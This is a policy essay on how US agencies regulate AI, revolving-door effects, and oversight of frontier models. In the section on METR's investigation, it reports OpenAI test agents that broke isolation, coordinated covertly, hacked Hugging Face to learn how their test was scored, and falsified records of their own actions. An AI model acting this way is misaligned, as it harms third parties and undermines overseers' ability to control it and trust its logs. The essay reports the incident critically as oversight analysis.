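A study of patent examiners supports the first prediction. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked decisions on more than one million applications to the examiners' later careers. It found that examiners who joined these firms had granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers.

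Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners simply preferred certain firms, or whether those firms filed better applications. The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners could not easily pick the strong ones. Examiners who later left were also 6.2 to 11 percent more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, which makes sense if they wanted a job in that area but did not know who would be hiring. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring the most examiners. The patents granted to future employers were also worse, as later inventors cited them 21 to 27 percent less often.

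The evidence on securities enforcement lawyers is different. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. If those who left had been trying to please future employers, they should have won smaller penalties.

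SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with lawyers whose later firms were in the middle of the range of specialization, those whose firms were at the 75th percentile had handled cases with 28 percent higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. More talented lawyers may both win bigger penalties and get better job offers, but the results held after the researchers adjusted for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving.

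They also found some signs of leniency. Lawyers based in Washington, and those who joined firms with many former SEC employees, had weaker results on some measures. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor more lenient than the rest.

The SEC study covers only cases the agency decided to bring. This is a large gap, because a lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation would not appear in the study. An investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that current and former SEC employees had often been in contact long before a case reached court. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC inconclusive.

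The evidence on bank examiners leans against capture but is less direct. Tabakovic and Wollmann write that earlier studies, which compared states or periods, tended not to find it. Such comparisons can show whether enforcement weakens when more examiners leave for banks, but they may miss an examiner who favors one bank. Tabakovic and Wollmann also summarize research that compared individual decisions by private credit-rating analysts. Analysts gave slightly higher ratings, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, to companies they later joined.

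These results may differ because the jobs do. An SEC lawyer wins large penalties in public, so defense firms can see the lawyer's skill before they hire. A patent examiner makes many routine decisions that few people notice and that supervisors often approve with little scrutiny. A firm that files patents also benefits directly from an examiner's leniency. A wider review of the research, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), likewise concludes that the revolving door's effects can vary by agency.

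By this reasoning, the risk in AI oversight would be greatest where officials make many decisions out of public view, such as a bank examiner's decision not to object to a model. It would be smaller in a prominent safety investigation, where good work could impress a future employer.

### Officials who moved

The best-known dispute over an appointment in AI oversight was about hostility to a company. In October 2021, NHTSA chose Missy Cummings, a Duke University engineering professor and former Navy pilot, as its senior safety adviser. She had studied automated vehicles for years and often criticized Tesla's Autopilot, which NHTSA was then investigating.

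Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that Cummings's record was "extremely biased against Tesla", according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Fans, Musk in Uproar as NHTSA Taps ‘Biased’ Safety Adviser* (2021). Tesla supporters started a petition for a review of the appointment. They also objected that Cummings sat on the board of Veoneer, a car parts company whose products included lidar, a laser sensor that Musk had dismissed and rival carmakers had adopted, as Fortune (2021) and Bloomberg reported. A regulator who favored lidar could have helped Veoneer.

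The Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety (CSCRS, 2021), a university consortium, defended Cummings's appointment in a letter to the transportation secretary that expressed "full support" and cited her work on testing automated vehicles. The center was not neutral either, since Cummings had been one of its researchers since 2016 and the Transportation Department funded it.

The financial objection was stronger than the one about criticism. An agency that refused to hire anyone who had criticized a product would lose many of the people who had studied it. A board seat gives the official a personal stake, though leaving the board and selling the shares would largely remove it. *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary “Missy” Cummings ordered to recuse herself*, an article on the Tesla enthusiast site Drive Tesla Canada, reported that Cummings had to stay out of all matters involving Tesla. If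 so, NHTSA had hired a rare expert on driving software but could not use her expertise in its biggest investigation of such software.

Officials have moved between the FDA and technology companies in both directions. Bakul Patel, who had led the agency's digital health work, left for Google in 2022. Troy Tazbaz, a former executive at Oracle, took over the agency's digital health center the following year and co-wrote the proposal for private AI laboratories. Oracle sells electronic health record systems, and both companies have an interest in how the FDA treats medical software. These moves do not show that either official favored a company, and the FDA would have struggled to find people with comparable experience who did not work in industry before or after their time at the agency.

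Some officials leave because the government gives them little choice. Sean Boyd, who ran the office of regulatory programs in the FDA's device center, retired from the Public Health Service in April 2025 and planned to return to the same job as a civilian. The FDA withdrew its job offer during a hiring freeze, and Boyd became a vice president at QualityHub, a consultancy, according to MedTech Dive. Rules against joining industry would not have kept Boyd at the agency.

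Such rules can also make hiring harder. Despite their findings, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that "cooling-off" periods, which temporarily bar departing officials from certain jobs, could discourage talented people from joining the patent office. The effect would probably be stronger for AI specialists, whom agencies already struggle to recruit. Keeping officials out of decisions about likely employers is a narrower remedy, although the Cummings case suggests that it can deprive an agency of needed expertise when it has only a few experts.

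None of these studies measured the effect of the revolving door on AI regulation, so their results apply to it only by analogy. A direct test would need many similar decisions that researchers could link to individual officials and their later jobs. NHTSA's automation team was too small for that, and bank examiners' demands are mostly private. The FDA's AI device authorizations look more promising, but researchers would also need to know who reviewed each application, where the reviewers worked next and which applications failed.

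## What the agencies did alike and whether missing expertise explains it

New York's consumer agency said that it was not an expert in AI, while American bank supervisors had employed model specialists for years. Both left AI testing to others, and the other five agencies mostly did the same. The table compares the seven cases as of early December 2026.

| Agency | Legal power | In-house knowledge | Instrument chosen for AI | Who evaluates the system | How failures came to light |
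|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (cars) | Standards, recalls and exemptions, but no approval before sale | Strong on vehicles and drivers; few AI specialists, and fewer since 2025 | Crash-reporting order, recalls, conditions on exemptions | The maker | Crashes and incidents on public roads |
| FAA (aircraft) | Approval of every design | Deep in aircraft software, recent in machine learning | Case-by-case approval and a roadmap | Mostly the maker's staff, with direct FAA involvement in AI projects | Two 737 MAX crashes, which involved conventional software |
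| Bank supervisors | Continuing examination | Strong in statistical models, less certain in language models | Guidance that leaves out generative AI; an OCC framework for examiners | The bank | Mostly private examinations |
| FDA (medical devices) | Refusal of risky products before sale | Many scientists, but a smaller staff since 2025 | Comparison with older devices, advance approval of updates | The maker tests and FDA staff review | Recalls and academic studies |
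| ONC (hospital records) | Voluntary certification that most hospitals need | Strong in record systems | Disclosure rule, which ends on December 28 | The developer and the hospital | University researchers' tests |
| EEOC (hiring, nationwide) | Investigations and lawsuits; no binding rules under Title VII | Strong in discrimination law; many statisticians lost in 2025 | Technical assistance, since withdrawn | The employer or its supplier | Applicants' complaints and lawsuits |
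| DCWP (hiring, New York City) | Rules, investigations and fines under a city law | None in AI, by its own account | Binding rule that requires a published calculation | An auditor the employer chooses | Academic searches and a state review |

### Old powers came first

Most of the agencies began with powers, methods or guidelines they already had. NHTSA used its recall power, the FDA compared AI devices with older ones, and the EEOC turned to guidelines from 1978. Even DCWP, which had a new law, took its formula from those guidelines.

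NHTSA shows the same preference in its rulemaking. In its March 2026 report to Congress, it labels its three new rulemakings "deregulatory" because each would adapt an old standard to cars without manual controls. By then, the agency's researchers had finished working through the last 23 of its existing standards but had not finished their introductory study of AI.

Other countries have also used existing institutions to govern AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators, and about four in five of the 144 existed before they took on AI duties.

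An agency can use an old power immediately, but the power mainly works on the kind of problem it was designed for. A recall works well when a car crashes, and the 2011 model guidance worked well when a bank's model produced a number. Neither helped much with a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or a chatbot that misstates the terms of a credit card.

Agencies also tended to ask what a company had done or knew before asking how well its product worked. ONC required 31 facts about a prediction tool but no minimum accuracy. DCWP required an impact ratio but set no pass mark, and bank examiners mostly judge how a bank validates its models.

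The main exceptions came when a company applied for permission. The FDA had to clear or refuse UpDoc's insulin app, and the FAA had to decide what evidence would be enough for a neural network that recommends altitudes. NHTSA had to decide whether Zoox's robotaxi was safe enough for an exemption, even though it had no standard for driving. An application makes an agency decide how good is good enough, at least for one product, while an agency that acts only after a product is on sale can put that decision off for years.

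Because companies did most of the testing, outsiders found many of the failures. University researchers found weaknesses in Epic's sepsis model, an applicant caught iTutorGroup, and state officials found potential violations that DCWP had missed. Bank examiners found some problems themselves, but they publish so little that outsiders can't tell how much they miss.

### What missing expertise explains

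A lack of expertise does not seem to be the main reason for weak oversight, because the agencies that knew most about AI did not demand the most. DCWP and ONC both wrote binding rules on AI without any particular strength in machine learning, while the bank supervisors, who had economists and modelers, left generative AI out of their guidance.

The banking agencies' own guidance makes lack of expertise a poor explanation. When a supplier withholds a model's code and data, the April guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies advises banks to learn what they can about the design and keep monitoring the results. When a bank must use a model before it has finished validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely. The agencies could have applied this advice to chatbots in a sentence or two. Their experience may have made them more cautious,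 though, because people who validate models for a living would quickly see how badly their usual methods fit a chatbot.

The agencies' level of AI expertise explains what they required better than it explains whether they acted. ONC and DCWP, for example, chose requirements that an official can check without understanding how a model works.

Missing expertise explains less about DCWP's enforcement. The city's technology office could have helped with investigations, but DCWP hardly used it. The department also didn't need to know machine learning to read another agency's complaints, yet Timko and Schmidt report that it did not pursue leads from EEOC cases or from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which the state's reviewers did examine.

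Agencies also lack some knowledge that others have and some that nobody has yet. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies. An agency can try to hire from those companies. But no government has yet written an objective test of driving skill that would satisfy the American statute, and a committee full of aviation engineers has spent seven years on a first machine-learning standard. More specialists would help an agency join that work, but they could not give it a finished test.

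### Legal power, money and politics

NHTSA's case most clearly separates the effect of legal power from that of expertise. With the same small staff, the agency can change the conditions under which Zoox operates but has no such control over Waymo's current cars. The difference comes from the law on exemptions, not from what NHTSA knows about either company's software.

Legal limits also explain why the EEOC could not write a binding rule on race or sex discrimination by hiring software, and why the credit union regulator cannot examine the companies that sell lending models. But the EEOC could have proposed a binding rule on disability discrimination, and legal limits do not explain why it chose technical assistance there too.

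The FDA had scientists and could refuse risky products, yet in January 2026 it chose to leave more decision-support software alone. This suggests that expertise and authority are not enough to make a regulator intervene. The decision may have been reasonable, and it may also have reduced the work of a shrinking staff.

Expertise also has limited effect without legal power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests advanced models, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But neither AI companies nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to listen to it. Similarly, the study of middle powers found that 11 of the 20 jurisdictions had set up an AI safety institute or something like it, but none had given that body the job of monitoring breaches of the jurisdiction's AI prohibitions.

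Money mostly explains how fast the agencies worked. The FDA's device center kept up its reviews, which company fees help pay for, while the amount of guidance it issued fell by almost half. A shortage of money also leads to a shortage of expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues for private alternatives to government regulation, says fixed pay scales and slow hiring make it harder to recruit specialists.

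ONC and the EEOC have both spent months undoing their own policies. Removing rules takes staff time, just as writing them does, so the two agencies were not simply too busy to deal with AI.

These reversals are easier to explain by politics than by missing expertise, since both agencies were carrying out a new administration's policy. Politics also explains some of the shortages, because the administration that wanted fewer rules cut the staff who would have written and enforced them.

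Politics explains less of what stayed constant. Under presidents of both parties, NHTSA has had no standard for driving software, and the FDA cleared most AI devices by comparing them with devices already on the market. New York City's DCWP was not under federal control, and it also waited for complaints.

Seven cases are too few to separate these causes neatly, particularly when one White House decision can change an agency's budget, staff and policy at once. Still, missing expertise looks like a secondary cause. It helps explain why agencies wrote undemanding rules and left testing to companies, but the biggest changes of direction came from people who had decided to regulate less.

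### The case for waiting

Some of that restraint may have been wise. Dickinson (2026) makes a general case for it in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing information they need to regulate a new technology well, so they have to guess how it will develop. Large companies help shape the rules, which then suit the products those companies already sell. The rules are also so slow to change that they can outlast the technology they were written for. Dickinson would rather have judges apply general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, to actual disputes.

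NHTSA's braking standard shows the danger of writing rules around existing technology. Its test assumes a brake pedal, which made sense when every car had one, but the test now obstructs cars that can stop without a pedal. NHTSA's research on such assumptions runs to at least four volumes, and the agency has only begun to rewrite its standards.

An early AI rule could become outdated much faster. Suppose that in 2023 bank supervisors had required every chatbot to answer 99 percent of a fixed list of questions correctly. Banks would have tuned their chatbots to the list. Three years later, they would still have been paying to pass the test, even though an examiner could have learned almost nothing from it about an agent that can move money.

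This is a strong argument against fixing a detailed test too early, but a weak one against collecting information or keeping specialists on staff. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, for example, led to recalls without forcing any design on carmakers.

Relying on the courts also has problems. People have to know that software harmed them before they can sue, and a rejected applicant or a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed often will not know. Mobley did sue, but after more than three years no court has ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated.

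The agencies also did not quite practice the restraint that Dickinson recommends. Several of them replaced formal rules with guidance and informal enforcement, which he criticizes as less transparent and less accountable.

### Whether existing law is enough

Companies often make a more practical version of the argument, that existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce to the White House science office, Richards (2025) asked agencies to examine how current laws apply to AI, remove duplication, and fill any gaps with rules that target particular harms and are consistent across industries.

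Reviewing existing law first is sensible. Fraud law still covers fraud committed with a chatbot, and a lender that uses a neural network must still give reasons for refusing a loan. The OMB memorandum of 2020 had asked agencies for a similar review, but most never published one.

But in the same letter, Richards asked the government to loosen several of the laws that already cover AI. He wanted discrimination claims involving AI to require proof of intent, a "safe harbor" for lenders whose models cannot easily explain a refusal, and lighter bank guidance for low-risk models. Each request may have merit, but the government cannot cite existing law as a reason to avoid new rules if it also weakens that law wherever AI makes compliance difficult.

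*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 federal AI documents with the views of 272 experts to look for gaps. The mismatch between coverage and vulnerability was largest for finance and health care. The experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of 24 kinds of AI risk, but only 93 documents mentioned it, and 36 of those described any controls in detail. Health care appeared in 170 documents, compared with 415 for national security.

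These figures measure attention and provide little evidence about protection. The collection includes proposals that never became law and mostly omits general laws that happen to cover AI. For example, it leaves out the 2011 bank guidance, which examiners applied to machine-learning models for years. Hung and colleagues warn that a gap in their data does not prove a gap in regulation. Their results are more useful as a list of areas to check, and finance is a good place to start now that the 2011 guidance is no longer in effect.

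### Fewer people for more work

Agencies also need staff to enforce existing law. Enforcing general duties may take more skilled staff than enforcing detailed rules, because officials have to work out what "unsafe" or "unfair" means for each new product.

Several agencies have been losing those people. NHTSA has lost a quarter of its staff, according to Senator Cantwell in Transportation Today's *Congress members warn ‘gutting’ NHTSA puts Americans at risk*. The agency is now roughly the size it was before it expanded under President Biden, but it also has a commercial robotaxi industry to oversee.

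The same thing has happened in cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that former officials and industry leaders fear the main civilian cyber agency can no longer help banks and utilities prepare for AI-driven attacks. A federal order calls for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced models, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, criticizes it for not specifying where the agencies involved will find the staff and money. The center adds that the order seems to rely for leadership on the Treasury Department, which knows the threats to banks but, in the center's view, lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI.

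Losing staff does not always make an agency worse. Some of those who left may have done unnecessary work, and an agency that reviews fewer low-risk products can spend more time on dangerous ones. But an agency making this argument would have to show that it had moved people to the harder work. NHTSA's automation office shrank to four people at one point, which suggests that NHTSA had not.

### How to tell waiting from avoidance

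An agency with good reasons to wait should use the time to collect the evidence a future rule would need. It should also say what would end the wait, keep the people who could write the rule, and leave some protection in place in the meantime.

NHTSA does fairly well on the first two points. It collects crash reports and has a target date for driving standards. In its entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, it promises measures for predicting and tracking safety outcomes as well as tests. It does badly on staffing, and it is removing barriers to cars without manual controls faster than it is writing rules for how they drive.

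The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI also looks like real preparation, since it asked specific questions and drew hundreds of comments. The agency's decision to leave some decision-support software alone is harder to defend as preparation. If the FDA doesn't enforce its device rules, including the duty to report harm, against a product, it has few ways to find out whether that decision was safe.

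The bank supervisors' record is mixed. Examiners have kept asking banks about AI, but the agencies still do not seem to have issued the joint request for information promised in April. If they issue it soon, with a deadline, and follow it with a draft, the April exclusion will look like a pause. Another year without the request would be good evidence that they are avoiding the subject.

The EEOC and ONC had already written their policies and then removed them, so they are not waiting for anything. DCWP still has its rule, but it is not learning much either, because it has refused to set up a way to find violations that doesn't depend on complaints.

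## What the record predicts for oversight of frontier models

The seven agencies oversee AI that does a particular task, such as reading a scan or ranking job applicants, whereas frontier models are general-purpose. Unlike the agencies, several of the bodies that oversee frontier models employ people who understand the technology well, but most have no legal power to make a developer do anything.

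### Who oversees frontier models in late 2026

| Overseer | Power over developers | AI specialists? |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | None; tests models by agreement | Yes |
| US National Security Agency (NSA), under a June 2026 order | None; assesses the hacking abilities of models that developers volunteer | Yes, in cybersecurity |
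| Britain's AI Security Institute | None when Britain set it up; tests models by agreement | Yes |
| European Commission's AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and seek fines | Yes |
| California, under its law SB 53 | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No; reports go to the state's emergency services office |
| New York, under its RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new office inside the state's financial regulator |

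New York City's consumer agency is a poor comparison for CAISI, the British institute and the AI Office, because they are specialist bodies. The comparison fits the two states better, since they gave the work to officials who normally deal with wildfires, banks and insurers.

CAISI, the federal testing office with strong technical staff but no authority, is now called CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now acting director. CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

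In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the move could lead officials to alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others thought it might bring the center more prominence and money.

The NSA's role comes from Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order is voluntary and the test is classified. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". The White House finished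 the detailed framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

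The EU's AI Office is the only specialist body in the table with strong legal powers. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them by fining companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Most leading developers signed a July 2025 code of practice that explains how to comply. The code asks developers to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but each developer appoints its own. A developer may also go without independent evaluators if it can show that the model is as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

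California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York wrote its law to begin a year later. Both resemble the rules American agencies wrote when they did not want to judge a product. California requires developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, much as ONC required disclosure of facts about hospital prediction tools, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk.

### Four proposals

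*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is the most detailed plan from a developer. Its author, Dario Amodei, is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on using AI to build its successors, and control over the pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

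The "embedded" evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some voluntarily. The arrangement is closest to bank supervision, in which an examiner gets to know one firm well. An embedded evaluator might be able to tell whether the company ignored a warning during training, which an outside tester cannot do by seeing only the finished model.

France promoted a weaker commitment, the Paris Call of November 9. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" without saying who decides when that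 is. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the document lacks enforcement power.

The *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Sara Jacobs, would strengthen existing agencies. Any agency that enforces a federal law could write binding rules on automated decision systems likely to contribute to violations of that law. The EEOC could then write a binding rule on race or sex discrimination by hiring software, which Title VII does not currently let it do. But the bill would be hard to apply to a frontier model still in training, because it covers the use of a system to make or assist decisions, and an agency would first need evidence that this use was likely to break a law it enforces.

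A fourth idea, from *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is for the government to license private verifiers, which would set standards and check developers against them. Developers that opted in would get protection from some lawsuits. The government could revoke a careless verifier's license, but because developers would choose their verifier, each verifier would still have a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals.

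### What METR could see at OpenAI

The best evidence so far on how outside evaluation works at a frontier company concerns an attack by OpenAI's own software. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

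OpenAI invited investigators from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned two days but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning.

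The results were embarrassing for OpenAI, and an evaluator hoping to please its host could have written a much milder report. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also researched how to falsify records of their own actions. Around 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. OpenAI said the investigation informed its own analysis.

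But OpenAI chose the seven questions the investigators would answer and limited the period to June 26 through July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the investigator from Redwood, lists what the agreement left out. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The scope also excluded the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

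The investigators therefore mostly answered questions about what the agents did. A regulator would probably have started with the excluded questions, which were largely about what OpenAI did. A report on the 737 MAX crashes that described only how MCAS moved the tail would have left out Boeing's unreported simulator test and the FAA's poor oversight.

OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that model was also off limits to its own researchers.

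METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. Its dependence on future access matters more. In an unusually frank footnote, METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in again. It says these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

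In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter praised the investigators but said that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers' engineers to help explain what went wrong, but it decides what to investigate, can subpoena records, and writes the conclusions itself.

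The investigation also had limits that no contract would have fixed. The records were so long that METR had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. One of them summarized an agent's deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. According to the LessWrong discussion, METR mostly used an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack.

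### Hopes from aviation and medicine

People who favor strict oversight of frontier models often point to the regulation of aircraft and drugs. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched all US federal agencies for cases that might hold lessons for advanced AI. It scored each agency on several measures, including how many restrictive terms its regulations contained, how many of its staff had doctorates and how heavily it had fined large companies. The FDA and the FAA both ranked in the top 5 percent overall.

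Anderson-Samways and colleagues meant the scores as a guide to further research and warned against reading them as endorsements. The warning was justified, because extensive rules and well-qualified staff did not predict how the bank regulators would respond to a new kind of AI. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC all scored even higher than the FDA and the FAA, but two years later all three left generative AI out of their guidance on models.

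The FDA and the FAA offer a stronger reason for hope, because a company that needs their permission has to answer their questions, whereas OpenAI could decide which questions METR asked. Aviation also has the NTSB, which investigates the FAA's conduct as well as the manufacturer's.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centers already working under government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors under the June order. Because their outside work is restricted, these centers do not depend on AI developers for money. The experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors similarly separated auditors' income from the companies they audited. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, but the NSA's classified standard would get its first outside check.

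Others expect regulatory capture. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. A slower race could help whoever is ahead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the September accord as "police yourselves". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic argued for regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture.

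A rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so Anthropic's interest does not settle whether the plan is sound. A better test is who would choose the evaluators, set their questions and publish the results. If the developer keeps those powers, the critics are probably right to expect weak oversight, even if everyone involved is sincere. The optimists are right that aviation and medicine have better oversight, but statutes created it in both fields, and the United States has so far relied on voluntary arrangements for frontier models.

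### Five predictions

Seven cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but they suggest what to expect from particular arrangements. Each prediction below depends on a condition, and outsiders could tell if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

**If developers choose their evaluators and set the terms, the evaluators will publish frank findings about models but little about the companies.** New York City's hiring audits suggest a cruder prediction, that tests will be narrow and bad results few, because employers choose the auditor and can withhold an unflattering report. METR's work already counts against that cruder prediction. Besides the OpenAI investigation, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The first prediction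 would be wrong if evaluators chosen by developers published several reports faulting a company's safeguards or its decision to release a model. It would also be wrong if government-assigned evaluators examined the same models and found no more problems.

Embedded evaluators would see more than METR did, but if they reported only to the company, outsiders would know as little about their disagreements with it as they know about bank examiners' private demands. Research on the revolving door also suggests that regulators are most likely to be lenient in decisions nobody sees, and evaluators may well hope for a job at the company they evaluate. Regularly publishing evaluators' objections, including those the company rejected, would provide good evidence against this worry.

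**If oversight rests on voluntary commitments, it will fade without anyone formally ending it.** The EEOC's documents on hiring software disappeared from its website because no law required the agency to keep them. CAISSI has already stopped publishing findings in much the same way. The September accord is even more fragile because it has no enforcement and its signatories compete with one another. The prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2027, all six companies had named their external auditors and published the auditors' conclusions, including some unfavorable ones. It would be weaker if CAISSI, without a new law, resumed publishing and criticized a company the White House favors.

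**If developers write the standards, they will agree on procedures long before they agree on limits.** The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The FAA thinks aviation's long-delayed draft standard on machine learning focuses too much on process. Europe's first standard for the AI Act covered quality management. The AI companies may move faster because there are so few of them. This prediction will be proved wrong if a limit on some dangerous ability is published and a signatory then holds back a model that exceeds it.

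**If a government must approve models before release, reviewers will come to rely on comparisons with earlier models, and refusals will be rare.** The FDA has cleared most AI devices by comparing them with earlier devices. A new model usually resembles the last one, so reviewers under a deadline will tend to examine only the differences. The EU's code of practice already lets developers skip outside evaluation on similar grounds. But small differences accumulate, and a model five generations later might do things that nobody had fully examined. This prediction would be wrong if reviewers regularly tested new models from scratch, or delayed one that was only slightly more capable than its predecessor. Even a lenient approval system would have the advantage of being mandatory, whereas developers can now choose whether to take part.

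**If Congress gives existing agencies power over AI without money for staff, most will write no rules, and the rest will mainly require disclosure.** New York City's DCWP got a new law to enforce but no new resources. It reduced the required audit to a calculation, then waited for complaints. Jacobs's bill contains no funding. It directs agencies to consult the White House science office and CAISSI's parent institute "as appropriate", and to report every two years on their rules, their hiring and the additional staff they need. These reports would make the prediction easy to check. It would be wrong if the first round of reports included several rules with performance requirements.

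The bill leaves a gap because an agency that writes no rule has to explain itself only if it has already determined that some AI system is likely to contribute to violations. An agency that never looks will have nothing to report. DCWP has encountered the same problem under New York's hiring law, with employers that decide the law does not cover their software.

### Where the comparison is weakest

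The seven agencies knew what each product was for. NHTSA cannot write a complete test of how a car responds to school buses, but it knows that the car has to stop for them. A single frontier model may both write software and give medical advice. It may also cause harm outside its assigned task. OpenAI's agents attacked an unrelated company while taking a hacking test, and even an excellent test of the assigned task would not have predicted the damage. Pass marks are therefore harder to set for frontier models, so agencies will probably rely even more on asking for documents and procedures.

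The small number of frontier developers could help or hinder oversight. DCWP had to find violators among thousands of employers, while a frontier regulator could assign a team to each of the six companies that signed the accord. But an evaluator with only six companies to work with would have a strong reason not to offend any of them. An experiment like Gujarat's, which compared hundreds of plants, would also be difficult with so few companies, although a government could randomly assign evaluators to models or incidents instead.

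Frontier models also change faster than cars or aircraft. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but by then wrote most of the leading developers' code. Jacobs's bill would have agencies review a rule within three years and then at least every five. A rule reviewed on that schedule could be out of date for most of the time it is in force. The speed of change strengthens the case against detailed rules, but it also makes waiting more dangerous, because a problem can grow much larger while an agency gathers evidence.

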